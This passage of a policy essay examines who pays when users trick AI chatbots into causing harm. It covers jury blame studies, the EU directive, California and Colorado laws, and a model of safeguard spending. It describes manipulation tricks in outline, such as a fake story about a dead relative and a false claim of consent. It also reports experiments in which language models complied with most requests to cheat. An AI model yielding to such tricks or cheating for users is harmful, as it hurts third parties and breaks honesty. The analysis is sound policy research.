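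The participants also did not deliberate. The AI received some fault in about a quarter of the records, so an average jury of twelve might include three people who would assign it fault in a given case. During deliberation, those three might persuade the other nine or change their own minds. Jurors who moved the AI's share to the victim would also have to defend their reasons to the others, whereas the participants only had to type a number.

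The leakage results come from 74 people. That is enough to show that leakage happens, but not to say with confidence whether users or victims receive more of it, or whether it differs between stories.

### The argument for joint and several liability

Nguyen and colleagues propose an exception for generative AI in states that have abandoned joint and several liability. If two or more parties carelessly deployed or used an AI system and together caused a single, indivisible harm, the victim could collect the full award from any of them.

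They argue that some of the blame people put on an AI ends up with its user, who usually has less money than the deployer, so the victim may never collect that part of the award. They also argue that jurors seem unlikely to invent fault against a blameless company just to reach its money. The evidence for the first point is reasonable, though it comes from few records. The evidence for the second is weaker because the participants had little reason to invent fault.

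The proposal has precedents in other fields. Nevada and Oregon generally make each negligent defendant pay only its own share, but both keep joint and several liability for certain kinds of pollution. Nguyen and colleagues also cite the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which covers defective products, including software, that go on the market after December 8, 2026. The directive would let a victim collect from either of two companies because it makes "economic operators" such as manufacturers and importers jointly liable with one another. It is a looser comparison because it does not make an ordinary user jointly liable with them.

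Opponents of joint and several liability say it is unfair to defendants who did little wrong. The American Tort Reform Association (ATRA), which campaigns for limits on liability, argues that a defendant who is 20% responsible should pay no more than 20% of the award. According to ATRA (2025), forty states have modified the rule. On Participant 33's figures, the rule would make a deployer with 30% of the fault pay $75,000.

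That cost is real, and it could fall on small companies as well as large ones, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. But when the user has no money, either the company or the victim has to bear his share of the loss. In this example, the victim has already had $25,000 deducted for his own fault. Making a careless company bear the user's share seems fairer than making the victim bear it too, although the argument is weaker when the company's fault is only one or two percent. A minimum fault threshold well below 51% would answer much of that objection.

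When jurors move the AI's blame to the victim, the court subtracts those points from the award, whoever pays it, and the exception cannot restore them. In 23 of the 97 records, the victim was the only one to whom jurors moved blame. In Raine, any of ChatGPT's blame that jurors moved to Adam would reduce his parents' award.

Joint and several liability also doesn't help victims if the jury finds the deployer blameless, because they can then collect only from the user. Among the participants whose pair of stories tested this rule, 44 of 52 assigned the deployer no fault in the kidnapping story, and 49 of 54 assigned it none in the weight-loss story.

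### When the user means harm

The proposed exception covers only unintentional harm, so it would not apply to a user who manipulated an AI to hurt someone. The question of where the AI's share of the blame goes would remain, and a rough calculation with Carro and Lagnado's figures suggests that the answer could matter even more in such a case.

When Henry openly ordered the hack in the fourth study, the blame ratings converted into shares of 41% for him, 36% for the negligent developer and 23% for the AI. The developer's share rises to 59% if the developer takes all of the AI's share, rises to 47% if the developer and Henry split it in proportion to their own shares, and stays at 36% if Henry takes all of it.

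Suppose Henry has no money and joint and several liability starts at 51%. For every $100,000 the bank lost, the developer would owe $100,000 in the first case, $47,000 in the second and $36,000 in the third, though its conduct is the same in all three. These figures come from moral ratings by people who had no legal instructions, so a jury's percentages would be different. But small differences in how jurors treat the AI's share could still change who pays.

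A lie might push the result towards the third case, because jurors who think Henry fooled the AI have a reason to treat its mistakes as his doing and add its share of the blame to his. They may also blame a deceived AI less, leaving less to reassign. If he had instead repeated an obvious request until the AI gave in, jurors might blame the AI more for yielding, and its share could more easily go to the developer, whose safeguards failed under pressure.

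## Laws on misuse, third parties and the AI's own conduct

Jurors divide fault within limits that legislators set. Legislators can make a company pay for harm that began with someone else's lie, or excuse the company because it never intended its product to be used that way. Laws passed since 2024 include examples of both.

The man who lied to a chatbot to get into his former partner's email account is a good test of these laws because he manipulated the system and harmed a third person. Suppose that he posted her emails online and deleted years of family photos from the account, and that she developed depression. Her therapy costs $10,000, a court values the suffering from her illness at $100,000, and he has no money.

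### The EU's directive on defective products

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a company can owe compensation for a defective product even if it was careful. The rules start on December 9, 2026, and do not apply to products already on the market by then, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. An existing chatbot can still become subject to them if an update changes its risks enough for the law to treat it as a new product.

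The directive treats software, including cloud software, as a product and an AI developer as its manufacturer. A phone company that offers the chatbot under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer. The two companies are jointly and severally liable, so the victim could sue either one for the whole sum.

She would have to prove that the chatbot was defective and that the defect caused her damage. The court must presume a defect if the company withholds relevant evidence, or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that a defect is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

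The directive covers only some kinds of damage. It covers her depression if doctors recognise and certify it, and the lost photos unless she can restore them from a backup for free. It does not cover the exposure of her emails, because it excludes privacy infringements that cause no other damage. It also excludes purely financial losses and claims by companies, so the hacked bank in Carro and Lagnado's experiments could recover nothing under it. National laws on privacy and negligence may still help such victims.

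The developer could also argue that the chatbot only gave the man information, which is not a product under the directive. This would be a good defence for an e-book publisher, but it is weaker for a chatbot developer, because her complaint is that the software failed to refuse.

### Whether a liar's conduct is foreseeable use

Under EU product liability law, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and courts must consider its "reasonably foreseeable use". According to the law's explanatory recitals, this includes some misuse, such as the predictable behaviour of children or of people who lose concentration while operating a machine.

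A man breaking into an email account is harder to count as foreseeable use, because another recital limits such use to what could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". His behaviour was predictable but not lawful. That recital is mainly about products that obviously malfunction, so a court might not apply the limit to every claim. The victim could also reply that the request was lawful as presented to the chatbot, since grieving relatives do ask for help with a dead parent's account, and that a safe chatbot would have referred them all to the email provider.

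Her better argument may be that the chatbot had a security weakness. The directive makes cybersecurity part of the test for defects, and one recital mentions a third party who exploits a vulnerability in a product. The drafters were clearly thinking of hackers, but a chatbot that can be manipulated with an obvious lie has a similar weakness. No product has to withstand every attack, so she would still have to show that the public is entitled to expect a chatbot to withstand this one.

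Her case would be easier if the user pressed the chatbot repeatedly, because a chatbot that recognises a dangerous request nine times and complies the tenth has failed at something it could do. It would be easier still if the user stated his aim openly, since the public can surely expect a chatbot to refuse a man who says he wants to break into somebody's account.

A developer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. That could cover a new kind of attack, but not a known trick such as telling the chatbot a story about a dead relative. The developer's own knowledge is irrelevant, so choosing not to test doesn't help it avoid liability. The relevant period lasts as long as the developer controls the product, so the developer of an online chatbot has to keep up with tricks discovered after release.

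### The same lie told by a victim

Once a court finds a defect, the man's malice doesn't reduce what the company owes, because Article 13 of the directive doesn't allow reductions for a third party's contribution to the damage. If national law compensates for suffering, the company would owe the full $110,000 in this example and could try to recover some of it from the man.

The victim's own fault can reduce or eliminate the award. The recitals give the example of someone who carelessly fails to install an update that would have prevented the damage. A court might apply the same reasoning to a woman who ignored a warning to change her password.

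Even if the company's safeguards are equally bad, a lie to a chatbot therefore affects compensation differently depending on who is harmed. If the liar harms someone else, the victim's award stays the same, but if he harms himself, as OpenAI says happened in Raine, the lie could count as his own fault and reduce what he or his family receives.

### What California's AB 316 rules out

In California, the victim would probably sue for negligence, so she would have to show that the company was careless. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

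The rule applies to the man as well as the companies, so he could not defend himself by arguing that the chatbot chose to explain how to get into the account.

Companies have rarely tried this defence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, found no case in which the defence had succeeded. It gives a Canadian example of a failed attempt. Jake Moffatt, a passenger, asked Air Canada's chatbot an honest question, and it told him he could claim a discount for a funeral trip after flying. The airline refused to pay and called the chatbot a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", but a tribunal ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

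The bill's supporters wanted to settle the matter before social media companies spent decades arguing it in court. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce said they understood the aim but feared that courts would exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved, even when it was relevant to causation or someone else's fault. The final version addresses that objection by stating that defendants may still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and may point to the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

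The company can therefore still blame the man. It can argue that nobody could have foreseen his story, or that his crime was the real cause of her losses. OpenAI's claim that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT is also a different defence from the one the law forbids.

The boundary could be hard to draw in practice because a company could describe the same event in either way. "The chatbot did it by itself" is a forbidden defence, while "nobody could have predicted what the chatbot would do" sounds like permitted evidence about foreseeability. Courts might distinguish them by asking what the company could have learned from testing. A developer that knows its system is unpredictable has foreseen that it will sometimes do something unexpected. The EU directive's recitals are stricter, and a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour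 causes.

Blaming the man can greatly reduce what the company owes in California. State law makes each defendant at fault liable for all of the victim's economic losses but only for its own share of the compensation for suffering. If a jury put 70% of the fault on him and 30% on the company, the company would owe up to $10,000 for her therapy and $30,000 for her suffering. Because he cannot pay the rest, she would receive $40,000, compared with $110,000 under the directive.

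### Colorado's exemption for unintended use

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) would not help her, because its liability rules cover only discrimination lawsuits over automated decisions. These include decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care, according to the legislature's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The law applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that a lawsuit by xAI could delay it (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

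A closer example would be a landlord who buys a tool for checking whether applicants can afford the rent and sets it up to screen out those from mostly Black neighbourhoods. Under Colorado law, the landlord is the deployer, but he is also the user, since he gives the tool its instructions.

Courts must divide liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. They must first determine whether the landlord who deployed the tool used it in a way that its developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. If not, the developer owes nothing under this section. The landlord remains liable and cannot use reliance on software as a defense.

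This exemption is a misuse defence with no foreseeability test. A developer could know that landlords often abuse its tool in this way and still escape liability, whereas under California's ordinary product rules foreseeable misuse is not a complete defence. The list limits how far a developer can exploit the exemption, since it cannot use its documentation to disown a use it advertised. The law also preserves any separate liability under other state laws.

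There is reason to treat a landlord who deploys the tool more strictly than an ordinary chatbot user. He runs a business, has his own duty not to discriminate and receives documentation of the tool's limits, while the developer may never see the applicants or the decisions. This argument is much weaker if the developer runs the tool as an online service and can see what its customers are doing.

### Planning for misuse under the EU's AI Act

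The AI Act imposes duties on companies before anything goes wrong, and authorities enforce it with fines that do not go to victims. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Unlike the recital in the product liability directive, this definition does not require the behaviour to be lawful, so it can cover lying to a system.

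Developers of high-risk systems must assess the dangers of such misuse, reduce them, and describe the known ones in the instructions. High-risk systems include many used in hiring and lending, but not usually a general chatbot that answers questions about email. These duties will start later than planned, on December 2, 2027, for standalone systems and August 2, 2028, for those built into other products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

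The act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to run adversarial tests, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. According to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026), the duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the recent delay left them largely unchanged. The tests may never include the story about the dead mother, but a company that has run them will have a harder time claiming that it did not expect people to lie.

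A breach of the AI Act could also help a victim in court. Under the product liability directive, courts presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.

### Intimate images

The EU has gone furthest on sexual images. Suppose the man instead uploads a photo of his former partner and falsely tells the chatbot that she has agreed to a nude version. From December 2, 2026, the AI Act bans some systems that generate such pictures, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* connects the ban to the outrage over Grok.

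The ban covers apps made to undress people in images. According to the legal text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it also covers a general chatbot if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The company must take foreseeable misuse into account and correct misuse that it observes or that people report.

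The recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which introduced the ban, mention users who get round safeguards. A company must guard against methods it could reasonably foresee, and a false claim of consent is surely one of them. Possible measures include training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse.

This rule deals with manipulation more directly than the others. A company that blocks open requests but lets through anyone who claims consent is probably breaking it. A trick that worked once but that nobody can repeat would not count, because the result must be reproducible. The company also does not have to stop someone from rebuilding a downloaded model to remove its safeguards. Repeated pressure is a less clear case, but if a chatbot reliably gives in by the thirtieth request, the result is reproducible and the earlier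 refusals are not an adequate safeguard.

The fine can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small companies. ComplexDiscovery reports that by June only eight member states had chosen authorities to enforce the ban. That matters less for large companies that build both the model and the chatbot, because the EU's AI Office generally supervises them.

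The man himself may be exempt from the ban, which would leave his case to criminal law. The ban covers people who use AI to make such images, including those who defeat safeguards to do so, but Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the act exempts individuals from deployers' obligations when they use AI for purely personal purposes.

American federal law takes nearly the opposite approach. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. The act punishes the man if he posts the picture, whether he tricked the chatbot or asked it openly. It does not require the developer to stop the chatbot from making the picture.

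Britain has measures aimed at both users and suppliers. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created offences of making an intimate image of an adult without consent and of requesting one, so a user could commit a crime before the chatbot answers. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, targeted people who make or supply AI tools optimised to produce images of child sexual abuse. In January 2026 ministers said they would also ban tools designed to undress people. A ban limited to such tools could miss a general chatbot with poor safeguards, which the EU's second test is meant to cover.

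### Where these laws differ from lay judgment

The table sets out how each law treats a company whose system a user has misused to harm somebody else.

| Law | What it covers | What the user's conduct does for the company |
|---|---|---|
| EU product liability directive | Injury, illness, and loss of property or personal data | May help it deny a defect, but cannot reduce the award |
| California's AB 316 | Civil lawsuits over harm from AI | Can support arguments about cause, foreseeability and the user's fault |
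| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Discrimination in certain automated decisions | Frees the developer if the use was unintended |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Systems for hiring, lending and similar uses | Little, if the misuse was foreseeable |
| EU ban on intimate images | Realistic nude or sexual images made without consent, and child abuse images | Little, if the company could have foreseen the trick |
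| US Take It Down Act | Publication of intimate images without consent | Leaves a duty to remove images, if the company runs the platform |

Under most of these laws, as in lay judgment, a malicious user and a negligent company can both be at fault. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed both heavily when Henry openly ordered the bank hack. The EU directive and California law would let a court hold a company liable alongside a criminal, though the company's fault might be harder to prove if the user had lied than in Henry's case.

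Colorado's law is more lenient toward developers than lay judgment is. In Carro and Lagnado's study, participants blamed the developer because it had ignored warnings from its own tests, though it presumably never intended anyone to rob a bank. Under Colorado's exemption, a similar warning about discrimination would not matter unless the developer had intended or promoted the discriminatory use.

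The EU directive, by contrast, is stricter on companies than people's own judgments are. Under the Path Model, people do not blame a company for an unintended harm that it could not have prevented. The directive can make a company pay even if it took every reasonable precaution, provided that the product was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Murray and Lombrozo's results also suggest that people hold an earlier party slightly less responsible when a later one intends harm, but the directive does not reduce the company's liability for that reason.

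The EU's image ban covers exposed intimate parts and explicit sexual activity, so it leaves out many of the bikini pictures that Grok made. But most people in YouGov's surveys also opposed letting AI tools produce pictures of that kind.

The AI itself cannot be at fault under any of these laws, though some of Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors assigned it a share of the fault. This conflict is limited, because people can blame one party and expect another to pay. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study by Lima and colleagues in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm done by machines but expected developers to pay more.

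### Whether the law should follow public intuition

One argument for following public intuition is that the law depends on people's cooperation. The legal scholar Paul Robinson and the psychologist John Darley have argued that criminal law loses moral authority, and people therefore obey it less, when it departs from what the community thinks people deserve. Best and Donohue's data suggest that civil juries can also resist a rule they consider unfair. For example, jurors who think a company did nothing wrong might find that its product had no defect.

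The counterargument is that liability does more than express blame. In a 1944 opinion that Nguyen and colleagues quote, the California judge Roger Traynor argued that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among the public. The victim of the email break-in cannot do that. This argument supports making a company pay even when nobody blames it.

Nguyen and colleagues also argue that the law would reward a company for cutting jobs if the company could avoid an employer's liability for its staff by replacing them with an AI agent and blaming the agent's autonomy.

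Public intuition about blame is also easy to influence. People blamed an AI more when Joo gave it a name, hobbies and a dog. If courts assigned part of the fault to AI systems and nobody had to pay that part of the damages, a company could owe less by making its chatbot seem more human. The blame people assign also depends on whether a survey asks them to rate each party separately or to divide a fixed total.

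These objections are strongest against giving the AI a share of the blame, because following that intuition would leave victims uncompensated. They are weaker against the widespread view that a company should be responsible for misuse it foresaw. That view doesn't depend on how human the machine seems, and it matches how California and EU law already treat foreseeability. Colorado's legislators could adopt it without making developers liable for every landlord's misuse by limiting the exemption to uses that the developer neither intended nor could reasonably have foreseen.

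## What blame costs a company and how much it spends on safeguards

A rule that makes companies pay for misuse they could foresee gives them a reason to prevent it. Blame costs a company money most directly through damages, because the company usually owes more when jurors assign it more fault. Blame can also prompt regulators to investigate, as several did after Grok produced sexualised images. Customers may leave, and a bad reputation may make it harder to recruit and keep staff.

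Some victims can't use all of these routes. The woman whose former partner lied to a chatbot to get into her email account may never have been the developer's customer. If she wasn't, she can't punish the developer by leaving, so she has to sue it or persuade regulators or its customers to act.

### A simple model of safeguard spending

Suppose a company considers only its own costs. It adds what it spends on safeguards to the part of the expected harm that it will have to pay for, and chooses the safeguards with the lowest total:

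Company's yearly cost = cost of safeguards + s × chance of harm × amount of harm

The company pays a share s of any harm that users cause by manipulating its chatbot. In an invented example, users have a 10% chance of causing $1 million of harm in a year if there are no safeguards. Basic safeguards cost $20,000 a year and reduce that chance to 4%, while strong ones cost $45,000 a year and reduce it to 1%.

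| Share the company pays | Cost with no safeguards | Cost with basic safeguards | Cost with strong safeguards | Cheapest for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $30,000 | $32,000 | $48,000 | None |
| 55% | $55,000 | $42,000 | $50,500 | Basic |
| 75% | $75,000 | $50,000 | $52,500 | Basic |
| 90% | $90,000 | $56,000 | $54,000 | Strong |
| 100% | $100,000 | $60,000 | $55,000 | Strong |

The bottom row is also the total cost to society, because someone bears the whole harm even when the company doesn't pay for it. Strong safeguards are best for society. Moving to them from basic safeguards costs the company $25,000 and prevents $30,000 of expected harm, so the company chooses them only if it pays for more than five-sixths of the harm.

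The 30% and 55% come from Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, in which two of the mock jurors assigned those shares to the company after reassigning the AI's fault. The users in that experiment had not manipulated anything, so this example uses only the percentages.

If each party pays only its own share, a company that expects verdicts to assign it 55% of the blame buys basic safeguards, and one that expects 30% buys none. The expected harm is $40,000 a year in the first case and $100,000 in the second. Blame leakage therefore hurts later victims as well as the one whose award it reduces, because companies that come to rely on it will spend less on safeguards.

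Under joint and several liability, the company must also cover the share of a user who cannot pay. If the victim is 10% at fault, the company pays 90% and chooses strong safeguards. But the juror who gave the company 30% also raised the victim's share to 25%. The company would then pay 75% and go back to basic safeguards, which cost it $2,500 less than strong ones.

Other costs of blame, such as lost sales, have the same effect as paying a larger share of the harm. If each successful manipulation caused $1 million in harm and also lost the company $100,000 in sales, a company that paid 30% of the harm would behave as if it paid 40%, and would buy basic safeguards. The incentive is weaker because many victims never sue, and some never find out how the harm happened. Insurance can weaken it further, since a company that pays the same premium whatever its safeguards has less reason to buy any,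 unless the insurer requires them.

### If careful companies owed less

So far, the company has paid the same share of the damages however careful it was. Under negligence law, a company that took reasonable care owes nothing. If a court accepted strong safeguards as reasonable care, a company that used them would spend $45,000 on them and pay no damages. A company that would otherwise pay 75% of the damages would then choose strong safeguards, because basic ones would cost it $50,000, including damages. A company that would otherwise pay 55% would still choose basic safeguards, which would cost it $42,000, including damages.

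It is unclear whether public blame works this way. Carro and Lagnado's bank-hacking stories never included a careful developer, and a good rating for cybersecurity did not noticeably protect the car company in Marcinkiewicz and colleagues' study. However, a few of Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors connected fault with missing safeguards. One raised the company's share of the fault in the weight-loss story from zero to 10% after considering that the company could have trained the AI to ask about existing medical conditions. That juror had just learned about joint and several liability, which may have influenced the answer.

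If people blame careful and careless companies equally after an incident, safeguards benefit a company only when they prevent one. The company then has less reason to spend money on safeguards than it would if people blamed careful companies less.

### How blame moves as the user does less

The company's share of the blame also depends on what the user did. McManus, Mesick and Rutchick (2024), in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, compared harms by human drivers and soldiers with identical harms by autonomous vehicles and robot soldiers. People blamed the human drivers and soldiers more than they blamed someone who had merely used a machine. When the humans were less involved or did not know about the programming that led to the harm, people blamed them less and manufacturers and technology executives more.

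The results were similar whether participants rated each party's blame separately or divided a total among the parties, so having to divide a total can't explain why the companies received more blame.

None of this work was about users tricking an AI. A user who manipulates a chatbot is heavily involved and knows what he is trying to do, so the same pattern would shift blame from the company to him. In the model, the company would then have the least incentive to strengthen its safeguards against the users who try hardest to defeat them. The effect may be small if the company was plainly careless, since participants in Carro and Lagnado's study blamed a negligent developer almost as much when the user ordered a crime as when he made an innocent request.

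Other research supports part of this pattern. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants held an AI's supervisor less responsible when the AI was fully autonomous than when it worked under supervision, but they held everyone else connected with the AI more responsible.

Blame is less consistent for surgical robots. *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* reports a survey in which 48.9% of answers blamed the surgeon when the surgeon made the decisions. When a robot malfunctioned while carrying out a surgeon's plan, 63.4% blamed the manufacturer. When the robot made most or all of the decisions, 39.5% blamed the surgeon, 25.1% the manufacturer and 21.3% the hospital. People seem to blame manufacturers mainly when a product visibly malfunctions, and a chatbot that acts on a user's lie may not appear to be malfunctioning.

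### Product tampering and algorithm errors

Companies dealt with sabotage by outsiders long before chatbots existed. In 1982 people died after somebody put potassium cyanide into Tylenol, a painkiller made by Johnson & Johnson, and returned the bottles to shop shelves. Although the company had not poisoned anyone, Tylenol's share of the pain-relief market fell from 37% to about 7% within days. Johnson & Johnson brought the product back in tamper-resistant packaging, which federal regulators also began to require.

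Customers who are afraid for themselves can thus force a company to improve its safeguards even if they don't blame it. That pressure is weaker when a user manipulates a chatbot to hurt a stranger, since the company's other customers may feel safe.

According to situational crisis communication theory, which advises organisations on protecting their reputations, people hold an organisation least responsible for crises such as product tampering. They hold it slightly more responsible for technical errors, and by far the most responsible for human errors and deliberate misconduct. Each kind of crisis is more damaging if the organisation has a history of similar crises or of treating people badly. With such a history, tampering threatens its reputation as much as a technical error normally would, and a technical error threatens it as much as misconduct normally would.

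A user's trick resembles tampering the first time it works. If the theory is right, the company's reputation suffers more when similar tricks keep working, so the company has a reason to block the ones it knows about. The research behind the theory mostly measured what people thought of an organisation and what they said they would buy, so the effect on actual sales may be smaller.

*When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Abi, 2021) studied mistakes by algorithms that nobody had manipulated. In one experiment, 157 Americans read that an electronics retailer's charity campaign had called Covid-19 the "Chinese virus". They could then donate some of their $1.50 pay to the World Health Organization through the retailer. On average, they gave 20.7 cents if an algorithm had designed the advertisement and 7.8 cents if managers had.

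In another experiment, participants thought an algorithm was less able to plan and act than employees who had made the same mistake, and they held it less responsible. The more responsible they held the algorithm or the employees, the worse they thought of the brand. This suggests that blaming an algorithm does not protect its maker.

Four more experiments tested when this leniency disappears. The table shows participants' average opinion of the brand after the mistake, with higher numbers being more favorable.

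| Feature of the algorithm | Algorithm without the feature | Algorithm with the feature | Human making the same mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a human name, Charles | 4.25 | 3.74 | 3.63 |
| Learns from past data | 4.76 | 4.21 | 4.20 |
| Judges personality instead of test scores | 4.46 | 3.76 | 4.28 |
| Works with the customer interactively | 3.82 | 3.41 | 3.48 |

With any one of these features, the brand fared no better than one whose employees had made the mistake. It fared worse when the algorithm judged applicants' personalities than when people did. Current chatbots usually have several of these features. The experiments predate ChatGPT, but they suggest that a chatbot company can expect little forgiveness just because a machine made the mistake.

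In later research, Malika and Maheswaran propose in *Person-Thing Orientation and Brand-Crisis* that the leniency depends on whether someone is oriented more towards people or towards things. De Freitas (2025), in *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand*, reports that people tend to blame the AI first, trust other AI systems less after one has failed, and blame a company more if it overstated what its AI could do.

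If customers also leave a company's competitors after its chatbot fails, the company bears only part of the damage that its poor safeguards do to the industry. If people punish exaggerated claims, a company can reduce the blame it receives by promising less, without making its system safer.

### Users who prefer a dishonest AI

Losing customers is also an unreliable penalty when customers want the AI to misbehave. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had people roll a die in private and paid them more for reporting higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. That fell to about 75% when they specified which number a machine should report for each roll, and to about 15% when they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

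The people who turned the dial towards profit gave the machine a goal and let it cheat for them, without tricking it or openly telling it to lie.

In other experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, and about a quarter asked for some cheating. They asked machines to cheat about as often as they asked humans, though slightly more often in a game about tax evasion. Humans and machines differed more in how often they complied. Human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money, while the language models carried out about 60% in the tax game and 95% in the die game.

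Those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. The findings about people are more likely to remain accurate. When participants could choose an agent based on its past reports, they preferred dishonest ones. A company whose AI refuses to cheat may therefore lose customers to one whose AI complies, while the cheating harms other people. In such cases, damages and regulation have to supply the incentive for stronger safeguards.

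The experiments also show that the developer influences how often users ask for harm. In the model, safeguards only reduce the chance that manipulation succeeds. A developer can also reduce the number of attempts by following Köbis and colleagues' recommendation to leave out controls like the profit dial, which let people avoid spelling out what they want.

Researchers tried adding warnings to the models' instructions. A ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the user's message, worked best, while a general reminder about fairness and integrity worked less well. The ban took only one sentence, but a company would need a different ban for each kind of misuse, which helps explain why strong safeguards can cost far more than basic ones.

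### The case against making developers pay

One objection to heavy liability is that it can make other people careless. A user who knows that the company will pay may not check what the AI is doing, and a potential victim may ignore security warnings. Reducing the award for a victim's own fault preserves some incentive to be careful, but in the example it also led the company to return to basic safeguards. When the parties divide the harm, increasing one party's share reduces another's.

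A negligence rule partly avoids this conflict, because other people still have a reason to protect themselves against harm that a careful company would not have to pay for. But the rule is difficult to apply, because a court must decide what reasonable care was, often for a trick nobody had tried before.

The objection is weaker when a user lies to hurt somebody. If he has no money, the threat of damages does not deter him, whatever share of the blame the jury gives the company, but criminal penalties and bans might. People who believe the company is responsible may feel freer to try. Köbis and colleagues' dial experiment suggests that people behave worse when they can avoid seeing themselves as the one who cheated, though none of their experiments varied who was liable.

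Heavy liability can also lead companies to make chatbots that refuse harmless requests, because a company pays for the harm its chatbot causes but may lose nothing when the chatbot withholds help. In the example, strong safeguards leave society only $5,000 better off than basic ones. Suppose they also block so many grieving relatives and worried parents that users lose $10,000 a year. Basic safeguards would then be better for society, but a company that pays 90% of the harm would still choose strong ones unless the refusals cost it more than $2,000 in lost business.

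Some companies might also withdraw useful products. A small developer that earned $50,000 a year from its chatbot before these costs would keep $20,000 if it paid for 30% of the harm, but would lose $4,000 if it paid for 90%. Nguyen and colleagues believe that the better incentives from joint and several liability would justify slower innovation by small firms, but we cannot tell from their experiment how many products companies would withdraw or how many injuries the rule would prevent.

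These objections are strongest when the trick is a one-off that the company could block only by refusing many honest people, and much weaker when the company has seen the trick before and can stop it at little cost. Neither the victim nor an ordinary user can fix the chatbot, so making them bear the cost does little to prevent that kind of harm.

### Spending on blame instead of safety

A company can also cut its costs by reducing the share of the harm it pays for. In the example, a company that pays 90% of the harm spends $54,000 a year on strong safeguards and damages. If lawyers and publicists could bring its share down to 30%, it would drop its safeguards and pay only $30,000 a year in damages, so it would be willing to pay the lawyers and publicists up to $24,000 a year. The expected harm would rise from $10,000 to $100,000.

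Companies try to manage blame. Prahl and Goh (2021) reviewed 23 AI failures, including what the companies said and how the media covered them, and identified an emerging strategy of exploiting uncertainty about who is accountable for an AI. According to McCombs School of Business' *Sorry, Siri*, Srinivasan draws on her own experiments to advise companies that have made an embarrassing mistake to publicise that it was "the fault of an algorithm and not a person".

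That advice may be honest, since an algorithm often did make the mistake, but following it doesn't make anyone safer. Srinivasan also suggests that companies advertise technological supervision of their algorithms and perhaps keep quiet about human supervision. In an experiment with 368 people, Srinivasan and Abi found that a car brand recovered better from an algorithm's error when it promised more technological supervision (4.71) rather than more human supervision (4.13). Participants had no information about which would work better, so a company that follows public opinion may choose the safeguard that sounds better.

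When a user has manipulated the system, the company's equivalent strategy is to blame the user. This saves it a lot of money where juries divide fault and each party pays only its own share, but much less under the EU's product liability directive, where the user's part in the harm cannot reduce the award.

### Evidence that blame changed safeguards

Large companies treat public blame as a financial risk. Srinivasan and Abi report that Microsoft in 2018 and Alphabet, Google's parent company, in 2019 warned investors for the first time that flawed algorithms could damage their brands. In a 2017 survey they cite, 78% of chief marketing officers were worried about this. These warnings show that companies were aware of the risk, but not that they spent more on prevention.

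Some companies have also added safeguards soon after an outcry. In 2017 an algorithm's error led Facebook to display anti-Semitic advertisements. Sheryl Sandberg, its chief operating officer, promised "more human review and oversight" of the automated process, including manual checks of new ad-targeting options. Participants in the car experiment liked this kind of supervision less, so Facebook was probably not just choosing whatever would please customers most.

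The order of events does not prove that blame caused the change. An incident also reveals a weakness, which the company might have fixed even if nobody had complained. X's curbs on Grok are better evidence, because X could already see the images Grok was posting before the public backlash. But governments were threatening action at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the change was due to public anger and how much to fear of penalties.

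A stronger test would compare similar companies that pay for different shares of the harm. The EU directive makes this possible from December 9, 2026. Researchers could test whether chatbots released in Europe after that date resist known tricks better than those released in the United States. But developers often release the same model everywhere. If European law led them to strengthen it, American users would get the stronger safeguards too, and the comparison would show no difference even though the law had worked.
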